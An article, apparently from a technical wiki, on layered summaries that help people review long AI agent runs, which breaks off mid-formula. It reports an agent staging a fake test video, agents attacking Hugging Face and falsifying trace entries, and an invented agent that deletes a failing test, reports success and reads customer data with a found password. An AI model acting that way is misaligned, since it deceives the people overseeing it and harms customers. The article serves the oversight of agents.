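# Layered summaries of long AI agent runs: overview first, details on demand

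## Long agent runs and the idea of a layered summary

An AI agent is a language model that can run commands, edit files and open web pages, choosing each action based on the result of the last. It can work on a large task for hours or days with nobody watching. A layered summary lets people check this work afterwards. The reviewer first sees a short overview and can open any part of it for more detail, level by level, down to the individual commands.

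An *agent run* is everything an agent does on one task, from the instruction to the final report. A *step* is one action, such as a command, a file edit or a page visit, together with its result. The *trace* is the recorded sequence of steps, plus any reasoning text that the system keeps. The *overview* is the top level of a layered summary, which the reviewer sees before opening anything. A *segment* is a group of steps that appears as one item at a higher level. *Expanding* an item, or drilling down into it, means opening it to see the level below.

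### How long runs have become

In August 2026, a team of agents running on Claude, Anthropic's language model, spent 11 days writing a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Anthropic reported in September that dozens of agents had produced 13 million lines of Lean and about six billion output tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). A researcher steered them only with occasional remarks, such as that one piece of the mathematics sounded like a high priority. At three quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, one person would need about 300,000 hours, or 150 working years, to read all six billion tokens.

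Runs have grown in number of agents as well as in length. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a later run in which 1,000 agents working at once reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours, with no researcher directing them. They used a third as many tokens as the earlier team, but that is still about two billion, spread over a thousand parallel traces.

Lean checks the proof, so nobody had to read either trace to know whether it was correct. Most tasks have no such checker, and a correct proof is no evidence about what else the agents did while producing it. In the 1,000-agent run, a classifier therefore checked every shell command and file edit before it ran, and a separate monitor reviewed each action offline.

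Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* gives human readers a timeline that condenses the 11 days into dated entries, a graph of theorems proved so far, and excerpts from the agents' reasoning. The timeline does provide an overview of the run, but it has predictable weaknesses. The graph dips on day 7 because the agents had rearranged the tree of theorems it counts, and a reader who skips the caption could mistake the dip for lost work. Claude chose most of the excerpts, and Anthropic did not independently verify the mathematical claims in them. Readers who want more detail on an entry will find at most a selected excerpt, not the full sequence of steps.

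### Who reviews a run, and what they already know

Often the reviewer is the user who set the task and must now decide whether to accept the result. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, Luu describes asking Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to find the change that had introduced a bug. After some plainly wrong answers, Codex named a plausible change and reported that a test had confirmed it. Luu asked for a video, and Codex produced a convincing one in which the feature worked before the change and failed after it. Luu was still suspicious, repeated the test by hand, and discovered that Codex had staged the failure in an artificial browser environment. Luu still thought Codex had saved a lot of time, since the next change it named was the right one. A user in this position does not know whether anything is wrong and has to rely mainly on the agent's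 own account.

A developer diagnosing a failure already knows from a test or a customer that the result is bad, and needs to find where the run went wrong. Such failures are common. In *Multi-step SWE*, Lin (2026) tested nine leading models on 69 chains of 5 to 15 programming requests. Each request was a multi-hour job that built on the code the agent had written for the earlier ones. The best model had a solve rate of 18.5%, and 38 of the chains were not solved by any model. Early errors carry forward in a chain like this, so the request that visibly fails may come long after the decision that caused the failure.

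A safety reviewer looks for misconduct, meaning steps the agent should not have taken, whatever the result. In a routine review, the reviewer doesn't know beforehand whether there are any such steps, and a working result doesn't rule them out. After an incident the reviewer knows more, though perhaps not much more. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers a July 2026 incident in which about 700 OpenAI agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two researchers from METR, an organization that tests AI systems, and a third from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining about 1,300 traces, most of them very long, often many millions of tokens. They knew that an attack had taken place but still had to work out which agents had done what, and why.

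The three investigators could not read everything, so they gave most of the analysis to AI agents, which often managed trees of sub-agents and passed up a small number of excerpts for people to inspect. This is close to a layered summary that agents build during the investigation, and METR's assessment of it was mixed. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages, which often failed to highlight the most important findings. One agent missed a large amount of data while making an early chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another described an episode without making clear that the behavior was malicious and deceptive, which METR considered substantially misleading. But METR also judged that nobody could have done a similar investigation in the same time without such help.

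METR estimated that over 7% of the raw traces contained entries that the agents had deliberately falsified. The falsified entries that investigators found were small tests and easy to spot, but they are a reason not to fully trust even the bottom level of a summary.

### An invented run

The following example of a software migration is invented, but such jobs are now ordinary for agents. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists software migrations among the work its newest models helped engineers complete.

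A company asks a coding agent to upgrade the database library of its payment service, the code through which the service reads and writes its records. The agent takes 480 steps. They form 40 segments, twelve steps each on average, under six subgoals:

1. Survey the code that uses the old library.
2. Install the new version.
3. Rewrite the database queries.
4. Get the tests to pass.
5. Check the upgraded service against realistic data.
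6. Tidy up and report.

At the end the agent reports that the upgrade is complete and that all tests pass.

Two of the 480 steps are real problems, and the agent had no permission for either. At step 212, under the fourth subgoal, it deleted a test that kept failing. At step 341, under the fifth, it used a password it had found to read customer data in the production system, the one real customers use.

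The final report is literally true, since every test that still exists passes. A careful user could catch the deletion without the trace by comparing the files before and after the run. But even a thorough review of the finished work will not show that the agent read customer data, because doing so changed nothing in the code.

Reading the whole trace takes four hours at half a minute a step. With a layered summary, the reviewer starts from the final report and the six subgoals, expands a subgoal into its segments, and expands a segment into its steps. A reviewer who has some reason to open the right subgoal and segment can then reach step 341 in two clicks.

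### Where the layered form comes from

Long before AI agents existed, interface designers learned to help beginners by showing them only a little at first. In the early 1980s, John Carroll and Caroline Carrithers disabled the functions of a commercial word processor that new users seldom need but easily get lost in. *Blocking Learner Error States in a Training-Wheels System* reports two experiments with this version, one on learning by doing and one on learning by the book. The reduced version made learning more efficient in both. The usability researcher Jakob Nielsen traces a family of designs back to this work. According to his *Progressive Disclosure*, beginners who used the "training wheels" version in the pair's 1984 study learned to type a letter faster and scored better on a comprehension test, while the control group spent almost a quarter of its time recovering from errors that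 the other group could not make.

Carroll and Carrithers blocked functions, so a learner who chose one got only a message that it was not available. Progressive disclosure, as Nielsen defines it, shows the most important options at first but still lets users reach the specialized ones, which appear on a secondary display when the user asks for them.

Nielsen's 2026 article applies the idea to agents. Level 1 shows the outcome of the run and any major action that awaits approval, such as spending money or deleting files. Level 2 is the full trace. He advises designers to stop at two levels because he estimates that each further level halves the chance that users discover what is there, though he admits this is not a measurement. The drawback for the 480-step run is that a reader who leaves the overview faces all 480 steps at once.

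Choosing what to put in the top layer is harder for an agent run than for a program. Nielsen's rule for software is to put frequently used features on the first screen and rarely used ones behind it. In an agent run, the rare step is often the one that matters, and a display organized by frequency would show hundreds of routine edits and hide the one use of a stolen password. Nielsen has a separate rule that risks and other facts critical to a decision must never be on a hidden level. But a person or program must recognize the password use as a risk before that rule can apply, and Nielsen notes that in a long run the agent decides what to show. The experimental evidence behind his article also comes from people learning to operate software. Looking for faults in finished work is a different task, so good results with word processors don't establish how well the design will work for it.

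The order of work in a layered summary also comes from information visualization, the study of how to draw large collections of data on a screen. In *The Eyes Have It*, Shneiderman (1996) summarized it in a line that designers still call his mantra: "Overview first, zoom and filter, then details-on-demand." He printed the line ten times, once for each project in which he had rediscovered it. He also listed seven tasks that a display should support, all of which have a counterpart in reviewing a run.

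| Task | Shneiderman's meaning | In the payment-service run |
|---|---|---|
| Overview | See the entire collection | Read the final report and the six subgoals |
| Zoom | Move in on items of interest | Expand "Get the tests to pass" into its segments |
| Filter | Remove uninteresting items | Show only the steps that deleted a file |
| Details-on-demand | Select an item or group and get its details | Read the command at step 212 and its output |
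| Relate | View relationships among items | Go from step 341 back to the step where the agent found the password |
| History | Keep the user's own actions, for undo and replay | List the segments that the reviewer has already opened |
| Extract | Save a sub-collection and the query that produced it | Send a colleague every step that touched the production system |

"History" here means the reviewer's actions, not the agent's, though the two are easy to confuse because the run is itself a history. Shneiderman complained that most prototypes of his day left this task out. When someone reviews a run, the history can also record which of the 40 segments anybody opened and which passed review unread, a use he did not have in mind.

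Shneiderman was thinking of maps, scatterplots and timelines, where zooming out makes every item smaller but leaves it on the screen, so a viewer can still notice a gap or an outlier. He cites displays that fit tens of thousands of lines of program code into one compact view. A written overview of the 480 steps mentions some and omits the rest, and a reviewer sees no trace of the omitted ones. A timeline of the payment-service run would at least contain a mark for step 341. The sentence "checked the upgraded service against realistic data" is accurate, but it doesn't indicate that step 341 exists.

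Shneiderman based the mantra on his own experience as a designer, called it "only a starting point", and offered no experiment to support it. He also said that a foreigner who knows the name of New Orleans but not its location may do better with an alphabetical list than with a map. Later critics also argued that an overview is not always the best place to begin.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

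To tell whether a display helps reviewers, we have to count their hits, misses and false alarms. A *hit* is a real problem that the reviewer finds, such as the deleted test at step 212. A *miss* is a real problem that the reviewer overlooks. A reviewer who objects to the deleted test but approves everything else, including the agent's reading of customer data, has one hit and one miss. A *false alarm* is a sound item that the reviewer wrongly calls a problem. For example, if the agent deleted a temporary file it had created an hour earlier, a reviewer who reported this as destruction of company data would be raising a false alarm.

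If a reviewer expands the right segment but overlooks step 341 among its eleven harmless neighbors, that still counts as a miss. The number of hits also means little without the number of false alarms. A reviewer who objected to all 480 steps would score two hits and no misses, but the 478 false alarms would make the review useless to the company. Someone who approved the run based on the final report would raise no false alarms and miss both problems.

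Designers already build layered displays for agent runs, and some have tested them with users. These displays could spare a reviewer from reading four hours of routine edits and leave attention for the few segments that need it. But the reviewer might also see six finished subgoals and the words "all tests pass", find nothing to object to, and approve the run. Does the layered structure help reviewers find problems like those at steps 212 and 341, or does it lead them to stop at the overview?

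## Dividing a run into levels

A person or a program has to group a run's steps before a reviewer can expand them. The grouping determines which other steps appear beside a given step and what label they share. In the payment-service run, a reviewer who starts from the six subgoals sees the deleted test among many steps taken to get the tests to pass, while one who starts from a list of deleted files sees it almost alone.

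People watching a film tend to perceive a new event when the location, time or goal changes, according to *Neural state changes during movie watching relate to episodic memory*. Designers can divide an agent run in similar ways, by grouping steps that served the same subgoal, happened close together in time or used the same resource. A resource is the nearest thing an agent has to a location, and can be a file, account, website or host (a computer on the network).

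Any way of dividing a run depends on a clean list of steps. Agents often bundle several commands into one action, such as a line that edits a setting, runs the tests and removes a file. *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems* (2025) splits these bundles into separate commands before grouping steps. Otherwise, a deletion can go unnoticed in a step that looks like a test run.

### How people divide activity

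People watching someone work readily see small events nested inside larger ones. In *What's Happening?*, Zacks and Tversky (1997) showed 32 students films of someone making a bed, doing the dishes, assembling a saxophone and fertilizing houseplants. The students went through the films twice, tapping a key whenever one unit of activity ended and another began. They marked the smallest units that seemed natural and meaningful on one pass and the largest on the other.

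If people see large units as groups of small ones, the boundaries of large units should fall on boundaries of small ones. On average, a large-unit boundary was 2.5 seconds from the nearest small-unit boundary, compared with 5.3 seconds expected by chance. The match was closer for familiar activities, making a bed and washing dishes, than for unfamiliar ones involving a saxophone and houseplants. Most reviewers know database migrations less well than dishwashing. They may therefore find less structure in the raw steps on their own and benefit more from a display that supplies it, though the experiment did not test this.

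In *Event Perception* (2007), Zacks, Speer and colleagues explain boundaries as failures of prediction. Someone watching a man scrape plates expects him to scrape another. After the last plate, the viewer can no longer predict what comes next and perceives a new event. According to the theory, this happens on several timescales at once. The end of one plate causes a small, brief rise in prediction error, and the end of the dishwashing causes a larger and longer one.

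*Segmenting Ambiguous Events* (Martin and Tversky, 2003) summarizes earlier work finding that people divide everyday activities into coarse units by object, and into fine units by the different actions on the same object. A person's coarse account of making a bed is therefore already close to dividing the activity by resource.

Their own experiments used animations of geometric shapes that chased each other or played hide-and-seek. Coarse boundaries again fell near fine ones, even when the film ran backward and the shapes' goals were hard to make out. Other participants watched each film five times before dividing it. They chose many of the same boundaries, but 69% of their descriptions were about intentions, compared with 39% after a single viewing. For these films, people could place boundaries using visible change alone, and knowing the purpose changed how they described the units. Agent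 traces are very different from animations, but a simple program that has no information about an agent's aims might still divide a trace in sensible places.

Badly placed boundaries can impair memory. Zacks and colleagues review an experiment in which commercial breaks at event boundaries improved viewers' later memory of a film, while breaks elsewhere impaired it. They also describe a computer program that taught people procedures such as assembling a musical instrument. Learners remembered the order of events better when the program emphasized boundaries that other viewers had marked, but worse when it emphasized boundaries from the manufacturer's instructions. An agent's to-do list resembles those instructions because it is written for doing the task, not for following what happened. Still, these studies measured memory, not how well people find faults, which is a reviewer's job.

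### Cutting by subgoal

To divide a run by subgoal, a designer needs to know what each step was for. *DiLLS* (Sheng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gets this information from the agents themselves. It covers teams in which one agent, the orchestrator, splits a request into parts and assigns each part to a specialist, such as an agent that browses the web.

DiLLS takes its three levels from Activity Theory, a framework psychologists developed to describe human work. In Sheng and colleagues' example of a volunteer event, helping the community is the activity, coordinating the volunteers is an action, and sending an email is an operation.

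| Level | In Activity Theory | In DiLLS | In the payment-service run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity | Work driven by a broad motive | Everything done for the user's request, including each revision of the plan | Upgrade the database library |
| Action | A process directed at one goal | One item of a plan and the agents that worked on it | "Get the tests to pass" |
| Operation | A routine procedure that depends on circumstances | One agent's turn, with its log | Delete a test (step 212) |

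DiLLS takes its questions for the orchestrator largely from *Magentic-One* (2024), which describes a team of agents built at Microsoft. In every round, Magentic-One's orchestrator must answer whether the request is complete, whether the team is repeating itself, whether it is making progress, which agent should act next, and what instruction to give that agent. A counter goes up when the orchestrator reports a loop or a lack of progress. Once the counter exceeds two, the orchestrator considers what went wrong and revises the plan. DiLLS also asks for the reasons behind each revision and the status of each action, and summarizes the individual operations after the run.

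DiLLS further divides each action into segments by grouping consecutive operations that received the same answer about progress. If an action took eight operations and the answers were yes, yes, no, no, no, yes, yes, yes, the reviewer sees three segments, of two, three and three operations, each with a short summary.

The top screen is a table with columns for the plan, its actions, their status (completed, failed or not started), the agents involved, and progress. A warning icon appears between successive plans, and hovering over it shows why the orchestrator judged that the earlier plan had failed. Clicking a progress segment opens a list of its operations with their results, and clicking an operation opens its log.

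Sheng and colleagues chose this design after interviewing eight developers. One pointed out that a failed action may not matter if a later one makes up for it, so looking at either alone is misleading. Others wanted to compare similar behavior far apart in the log. DiLLS therefore has filters that regroup operations by agent, status or keyword, regardless of when they happened.

Dividing a run by subgoal groups the attempts, tests and corrections that served one purpose, which a developer needs to see together to understand a failure. But it separates related events that served different purposes. Suppose the payment-service agent found the production password at step 58, while surveying the old code. It used the password at step 341, under "Check the upgraded service against realistic data", so the discovery and the use are four subgoals apart.

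The method also depends on having an orchestrator. No single agent holds the overall plan in systems where agents plan as they go or talk to each other directly. Sheng and colleagues expect that someone would have to infer the actions in those systems from the low-level trace, perhaps with a separate observer agent.

### The agent's own account as structure

The progress column in DiLLS shows the orchestrator's assessment of its own team's work. In the user study, participants found more failures with DiLLS than with a plain log. One participant noticed that a revised plan had achieved nothing new. The agents had again found an article's web address and again failed to extract the information from the article, but the system counted this as progress. She opened the details and concluded that the agents' assessment did not account for what earlier plans had already obtained. The layers let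 her check the claim against the operations below it, but she had to be suspicious enough to look.

In the case of the deleted test, the agent's truthful answers could mislead a reviewer. Suppose the payment-service agent tried and failed to repair the test from step 201 to step 211, then deleted it at step 212, and the remaining tests passed. Asked whether it was making progress, the agent could truthfully answer no through step 211 and yes from step 212 on. A display that groups steps as DiLLS does would put the deletion at the start of a segment marked as progress, but a reviewer looking for trouble would probably open the segment with the failed attempts.

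A plan is an even weaker guide to what happened. *Magentic-One* describes its plan as a hint that neither the orchestrator nor the other agents have to follow exactly. Agents can therefore skip planned work or do work that isn't in the plan. In the library upgrade, the agent read customer data without permission at step 341. No plan for an upgrade would include that, so the step ends up under whatever item was current at the time.

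Some systems limit what agents can claim. *MechMath Agent Team* (2026) describes a group of mathematical research agents with a ledger that lists each task's number, description, owner and status. Only the orchestrator can change the ledger, and only under fixed conditions. This prevents the other agents from inventing progress in vague prose, but reviewers still have to trust the orchestrator.

Zhou (2025), in *OrchVis*, goes further and attaches conditions to each goal that a program can check. One of his examples of a goal is to have a confirmed ticket from Atlanta to San Francisco for under $400. For each goal the program computes a satisfaction score

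$$S = \frac{\text{required conditions met}}{\text{all required conditions}} + \lambda \times \frac{\text{preferences met}}{\text{all preferences}}$$

where λ sets how much the preferences count. This replaces the agent's opinion with a test, but somebody has to choose the right conditions. "All tests pass" holds after step 212. "Every test that existed before the run still exists" does not.

OrchVis shows only the top-level goals at first, and Zhou argues that the steps behind an achieved goal should stay hidden because users look at the process mainly when a result seems wrong. This suits a user who wants a flight booked, but a safety reviewer also needs to see the steps behind achieved goals. Both problems in the payment-service run occurred in such steps. Zhou leaves user testing for future work.

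### Finding subgoals with another model

A designer who doesn't want to rely on the agent's plan can have another model divide the trace after the run. *InconLens* (Yan, Wen and colleagues, 2026) does this to compare repeated runs of the same task. It first extracts the orchestrator's messages and turns each into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. It then compares neighboring messages and proposes a boundary wherever the similarity drops below a threshold. A language model describes each segment and merges near-duplicates. Finally, a developer confirms, renames, merges, splits or discards the proposed segments.

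Yan and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries depend on the threshold and on local noise, which is one reason they let a person make the final decision. They start from the orchestrator's messages, which removes low-level clutter but can also hide what worker agents did. If the orchestrator never mentioned a worker's step, as could easily be the case with step 341, that step cannot produce a boundary or a label.

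In *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a language model proposes a list of subtasks based on examples of how people solved similar tasks. It then checks the list against the log and corrects subtasks that do not match what happened. The model also sorts each agent's work into observations, thoughts, actions and results.

Wang and colleagues place items under subtasks and also link them across branches, so the result is a graph. Links between subtasks and between agents show how an earlier deviation could have caused a later error. Links between steps show which output of one step became an input of another. One of these would connect step 58, where the agent found the password, to step 341, where it used it, which dividing the run by subgoal had separated. Reviewers can check the links between steps against the log, but the causal links are a model's hypotheses.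 Tracing failures through such graphs still often leads to the wrong step.

An agent can also mark the boundaries itself during the run. In *Trajectories That Segment Themselves* (2026), a coding agent must declare each new hypothesis about a bug when it adopts it, and all steps until the next declaration form one phase. Nobody has to reconstruct the agent's purpose later, and each phase comes with a claim that a reviewer can test. If the payment-service agent had declared "this test is out of date" before step 212, the reviewer could have checked whether that was true. However, an agent could hide its reasons by declaring something else.

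### Cutting by time

Dividing a run by time requires only the order of the steps and, in some versions, their timestamps. The crudest version uses fixed windows, such as every hour or every 60 steps. It works on any trace and gives windows of predictable size, but it often splits a task in the middle.

The program can also start a new segment wherever nothing happened for, say, ten minutes. Such gaps mark a change of subject less reliably in an agent's trace than in a person's working day, because a test suite may only have been running or the agent may have been waiting for approval.

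Splitting a run where the phase changes comes closer to its natural boundaries. The program labels each step by kind and merges consecutive steps that have the same label. *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems* uses this procedure, known as run-length encoding, so that ten successive edits become one phase. *AgentLens* (2026) uses four labels: exploration, implementation, verification, and orchestration, which covers bookkeeping and reasoning. Its labels depend on earlier edits as well as the tool's name. For example, reading a test file counts as exploration before the agent has changed any code but may count as verification afterwards.

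Finer labels can show patterns that a reviewer may care about. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) uses 13 labels, all assigned by fixed text rules, including one for a failed test and one for editing a file again. But finer labels can also split a run into many short phases. An agent that tests after every edit changes phase every step or two, so 480 steps could yield more than a hundred phases. A usable display then needs an extra rule, such as a minimum phase length of five steps.

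Dividing a run by time keeps causes near their immediate effects and shows what else was happening around a suspicious step. It is also the obvious way to align the work of many agents that ran in parallel, as in the thousand-agent proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. But it splits up any job that the agent interrupted and later resumed, and readers can't tell much from a time range about what the agent did in it.

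### Cutting by resource

To divide a run by resource, a program reads each tool call and records which files the call read, edited or deleted, which hosts it contacted, and which accounts it used. The program then lists all the steps that involved each resource.

Grouping the steps by resource produces an index like the one at the back of a book. Subgoals form a tree, in which each of the 480 steps belongs to one segment of one subgoal, but a step can involve several resources. Step 341 touched the production host, the customer table and the account whose password the agent had found. The index lists it under all three, so the entries add up to more than 480. A tree would list the step under only one resource, and readers who looked under the other two would miss it.

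An index can also group steps by what the agent did. *Event structure in perception and conception* (Zacks and Tversky, 2001) points out that people organize events by kind as well as by part and whole. Grouping by kind would, for example, put all deletions together, regardless of their subgoal or when they happened.

Identifying the actions in a run doesn't require a language model, since tool logs usually contain each tool's name and arguments. *What Resolve Rate Hides* (2026) describes TraceProbe, a program that uses fixed rules to convert logs from different agent systems into a common format. It records each action's type, target, timing and errors. For a code change, it can also identify the function or class where the change was made. Such parsing works at scale. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (2026) uses a fixed parser to process 143,209 runs by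 125 configurations of coding agents.

Rules produce the index, so it doesn't inherit the agent's view of what mattered, but it still depends on what the log records. If the agent writes a script that deletes files and then runs it, the tool call that runs the script may contain only its name. The designer needs operating system records to see the deletions, and database records to see any queries. The agent should not be able to alter these records, because METR's investigators found falsified entries in agents' traces.

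An index doesn't include the reasons for the agent's actions, and it can be long. An agent that reads 300 files produces 300 entries, nearly all of them harmless, so the designer has to put deletions, new hosts and borrowed accounts ahead of ordinary reads.

*TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to errors, grouping them by the instruction or fact they contradict, even when they are far apart in the trace. One misunderstanding can affect the plan, an action and the final check, and would appear as three errors in a list ordered by time. In the payment-service run, the entry for a rule against entering the production system would include the login, the query and the decision to use the password. This grouping needs a language model to recognize the contradiction, so it lacks the independence of an index built from tool logs.

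### The payment-service run, cut three ways

The following table applies each cut to the same 480 steps. The time cut uses windows of 60 steps.

| Cut | What the reviewer sees first | The deleted test, step 212 | The customer data, step 341 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgoal | Six subgoals | One of twelve steps in "Fix failing tests", under "Get the tests to pass" | One of twelve steps in "Compare query results", under "Check the upgraded service against realistic data" |
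| Time | Eight windows | In the fourth window, steps 181 to 240 | In the sixth window, steps 301 to 360 |
| Resource | Lists of files, hosts and accounts | In a list of nine deleted files, as the only one that existed before the run | The only step listed under the production host, and listed again under the account and the customer table |

"Fix failing tests" accurately describes what the agent was trying to do, but it leaves out the deletion. The deletion stands out in a list of deleted files because the other eight are temporary files that the agent had made itself. Dividing the run by phase instead of into fixed windows would not help much, because none of the four labels in *AgentLens* is reserved for deletions, and reading customer data to check a result could be labeled verification.

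Dividing the run by resource works well here partly because both problems involve an unusual resource or a rare kind of action. If the agent had kept the test but rewritten it so that it could never fail, the index would have contained one more edit to a file that the agent edited often. A reviewer would have more reason to open that edit if they knew it came after eleven failed repairs, which they would learn from the subgoal or the sequence of actions.

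### Measuring agreement about boundaries

Two people, or a person and a program, will rarely divide the same trace in exactly the same way. The simplest score counts exact matches, so a boundary that is one step off counts as completely wrong. *Segmentation Similarity and Agreement* (2012) warns that this greatly overstates the error, since near misses are common and often reflect the difficulty of the task.

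Researchers who divide texts into topics therefore slide a window along the sequence. Their most used scores, according to *Recent Trends in Linear Text Segmentation* (2024), are P<sub>k</sub>, WindowDiff and F1, which in its simplest form relies on exact matches. For P<sub>k</sub>, one takes every pair of steps that are k steps apart and asks whether the two segmentations agree that the pair is in the same segment. WindowDiff asks instead whether they have the same number of boundaries between the two steps. With N steps in total,

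$$P_k = \frac{\text{pairs on which "same segment" differs}}{N-k}, \qquad \text{WindowDiff} = \frac{\text{pairs on which the boundary count differs}}{N-k}$$

Zero means full agreement on both scores. The usual k is half the average segment length, as *Problem-Oriented Segmentation and Retrieval* (2024) explains.

Take a stretch of 36 steps that a reviewer has divided into three segments of twelve, with boundaries after steps 12 and 24. Then k is 6, and there are 30 pairs to compare. Three programs each make one mistake:

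| Program's boundaries | Mistake | Exact-match F1 (higher is better) | P<sub>k</sub> (lower is better) | WindowDiff (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 13 and 24 | One boundary a step late | 0.50 | 2/30 = 0.07 | 2/30 = 0.07 |
| After 24 | One boundary missing | 0.67 | 6/30 = 0.20 | 6/30 = 0.20 |
| After 12, 14 and 24 | One boundary too many | 0.80 | 2/30 = 0.07 | 6/30 = 0.20 |

F1 combines the share of proposed boundaries that are right with the share of true boundaries that the program found. It ranks the program that placed the boundary one step late below the one that left it out, which is wrong for this purpose. Both window scores correct that, because the late boundary changes the result for only the pairs 7–13 and 13–19.

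P<sub>k</sub> and WindowDiff score the extra boundary after step 14 differently. Steps 9 and 15 are in different segments in both the program's and the reviewer's divisions, so P<sub>k</sub> counts no error for that pair, even though the program put two boundaries between them and the reviewer put one. WindowDiff compares the number of boundaries, so it counts an error. Pevzner and Hearst proposed WindowDiff in 2002 to fix this and other faults in P<sub>k</sub>. *Text Segmentation using Named Entity Recognition and Co-reference Resolution* (2016) lists these faults. WindowDiff is still in use, and *Beyond Sub-Gaussian Detector Scores* (2026) applies it to texts written partly by people and partly by language models.

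Unless the ends of a sequence are padded, mistakes near them fall into fewer windows, so both scores penalize them less. Both scores also count steps, which gives a half-hour test run the same weight as listing a folder. Versions of the scores based on time can reduce this problem. Neither score applies to a resource index, where a step can belong to several groups.

For reviewing, the main difficulty is that the human-made reference can itself obscure problems. If a person put the deleted test in the middle of "Fix failing tests", a program that does the same gets a perfect score. Good agreement shows that a program divides a run the way people do, which makes the levels easier to follow. Only a test with known problems can show whether the division exposes them.

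### Depth and number of items

A tree with d levels and b items in each list can hold b<sup>d</sup> steps. Two levels with 22 items per list can hold 480 steps, as can three levels with eight. A reviewer who goes straight to one step reads about 44 lines with two levels and 24 with three, compared with up to 480 in a flat list. The payment-service run has six subgoals, about seven segments in each subgoal and twelve steps in each segment, so the reviewer reads about 25 lines.

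Each extra level adds a choice, however, and a reviewer who chooses wrongly will miss the problem. Suppose a reviewer picks the right item 80% of the time. With two levels of 22 items, the reviewer makes one choice before reading the steps and reaches the right list 80% of the time. With three levels of eight, the reviewer makes two choices and reaches the right list only 64% of the time. The real odds depend on the labels and on how many items are in each list. Researchers have studied this trade-off mainly in menus.

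Studies of how people divide short films are only a rough guide to dividing a run. In *IBES*, a paper on a tool for writing instructions, participants divided one procedure into an average of 4.6 coarse and 12.0 fine segments, and another into 6.1 and 18.1. Martin and Tversky's viewers marked 8.5 coarse and 20.7 fine units in an 84-second animation. People therefore marked about five to eight large units, each containing two or three small ones. Six subgoals fit that range, but if each item were split into only three, a 480-step run would need six levels, which is far too many to click through.

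Some parts of a run can be divided more finely than others. Martin and Tversky note that people divide unfamiliar or unpredictable activity more finely, and a display can do the same. Two hundred similar query edits may need only one segment, while the dozen steps before and after an unexpected login should get several. The level of detail reviewers need also changes as they work. The developers Yan and colleagues interviewed wanted coarse units at the start and finer ones once they had a suspicion, so InconLens lets them split and merge units.

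The level of detail can also depend on how far a step is from the one being examined. Qi and colleagues' program keeps a full, a medium and a brief version of every step. When it checks a step for errors, it uses the full version of that step, the medium versions of the previous two, and the brief versions of everything earlier. They designed this for a language model with limited room for text, but a human reviewer could use the same arrangement to read step 341 in full and still see where it fits in the run.

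### When to show two cuts side by side

One way of dividing the run is enough when it matches the reviewer's question. A developer who knows that the new queries return wrong results can go to the subgoal where the agent wrote them, and an administrator who wants to know what happened to one database can look it up in the index. A safety reviewer doing a routine review has no such question. To recognize that something is wrong, they may need both the subgoals, which show why a step happened, and the index, which shows what it touched.

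The two also work as a check on each other if the designer crosses them. This table counts steps in the payment-service run by subgoal and by three entries from the index:

| Subgoal | Deleted a file that existed before the run | Used the test database | Used the production database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey the old code | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Install the new version | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Rewrite the queries | 0 | 31 | 0 |
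| Get the tests to pass | 1 | 58 | 0 |
| Check against realistic data | 0 | 47 | 1 |
| Tidy up and report | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both problems appear as a lone 1, and clicking either number would take the reviewer straight to the step. The table also gives the reviewer reason to ask why getting tests to pass required deleting a file. Problems would be harder to spot in a real run, because the designer has to choose the columns without knowing where the problems are, and a table with hundreds of resources would contain many lone 1s that don't indicate a problem. Limiting the columns to deletions, borrowed accounts and systems outside the task reduces these false alarms, but it misses any problem that involves only ordinary resources.

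## Summarizing upward from steps to overview

Once a run has levels, a language model can fill them in from the bottom. For the payment-service run, with its 480 steps in 40 segments under six subgoals, the procedure is:

1. A program numbers every step and saves its full text where the agent cannot alter it.
2. The model reads the twelve or so steps of one segment and summarizes them, listing after each claim the steps that support it. It does this for all 40 segments.
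3. The model reads the segment summaries under one subgoal and summarizes those. Each claim inherits the step numbers of the claims it draws on. The model does this for all six subgoals.
4. The model summarizes the six subgoal summaries into the overview, again carrying the numbers along.
5. A program checks that every claim has at least one step number, and that the number belongs to the part of the run the claim describes.

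This takes 47 model calls in three summarizing stages. If a segment summary is wrong, the subgoal summary and the overview will probably repeat the mistake, and a reviewer who only compares the summaries will miss it because they agree. Claims in the overview should therefore link directly to steps as well as to the subgoal summaries.

Fixed rules can do part of this work. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) describe a program that gives each piece of evidence in a trace an identifier and keeps its original text and location. It groups the pieces into behaviors without using a language model. Each behavior consists of a demand, the agent's action and the response. They tested the program on 100 real coding sessions in which a user later objected to one of the agent's decisions. Eight models had to find that decision in the part of the trace before the objection.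 Given the plain trace, they cited at least one correct piece of evidence in 34% to 55% of sessions, depending on the model. Every model improved with the grouped evidence, and the range was 37% to 61%. GPT-5.6 Terra cited the right evidence more often but described the decision slightly less accurately, so citing the right evidence doesn't guarantee that the claim it supports is right.

Links also do nothing about omissions, since a step that no claim mentions has no link pointing to it.

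### From news archives and novels to agent runs

The layered form of summary is older than agents. In 2014, Christensen, Soderland and colleagues, in *Hierarchical Summarization*, presented SUMMA, a program that turned 300 news articles about one topic into a tree of short summaries. Clicking a sentence opened a summary with more detail about it. SUMMA first divided the sentences by date, looking for bursts of coverage, and then searched for the set of summaries X with the highest score

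$$F(X) = \mathrm{Sal}(X) + \beta\,\mathrm{PCoh}(X) + \gamma\,\mathrm{CCoh}(X)$$

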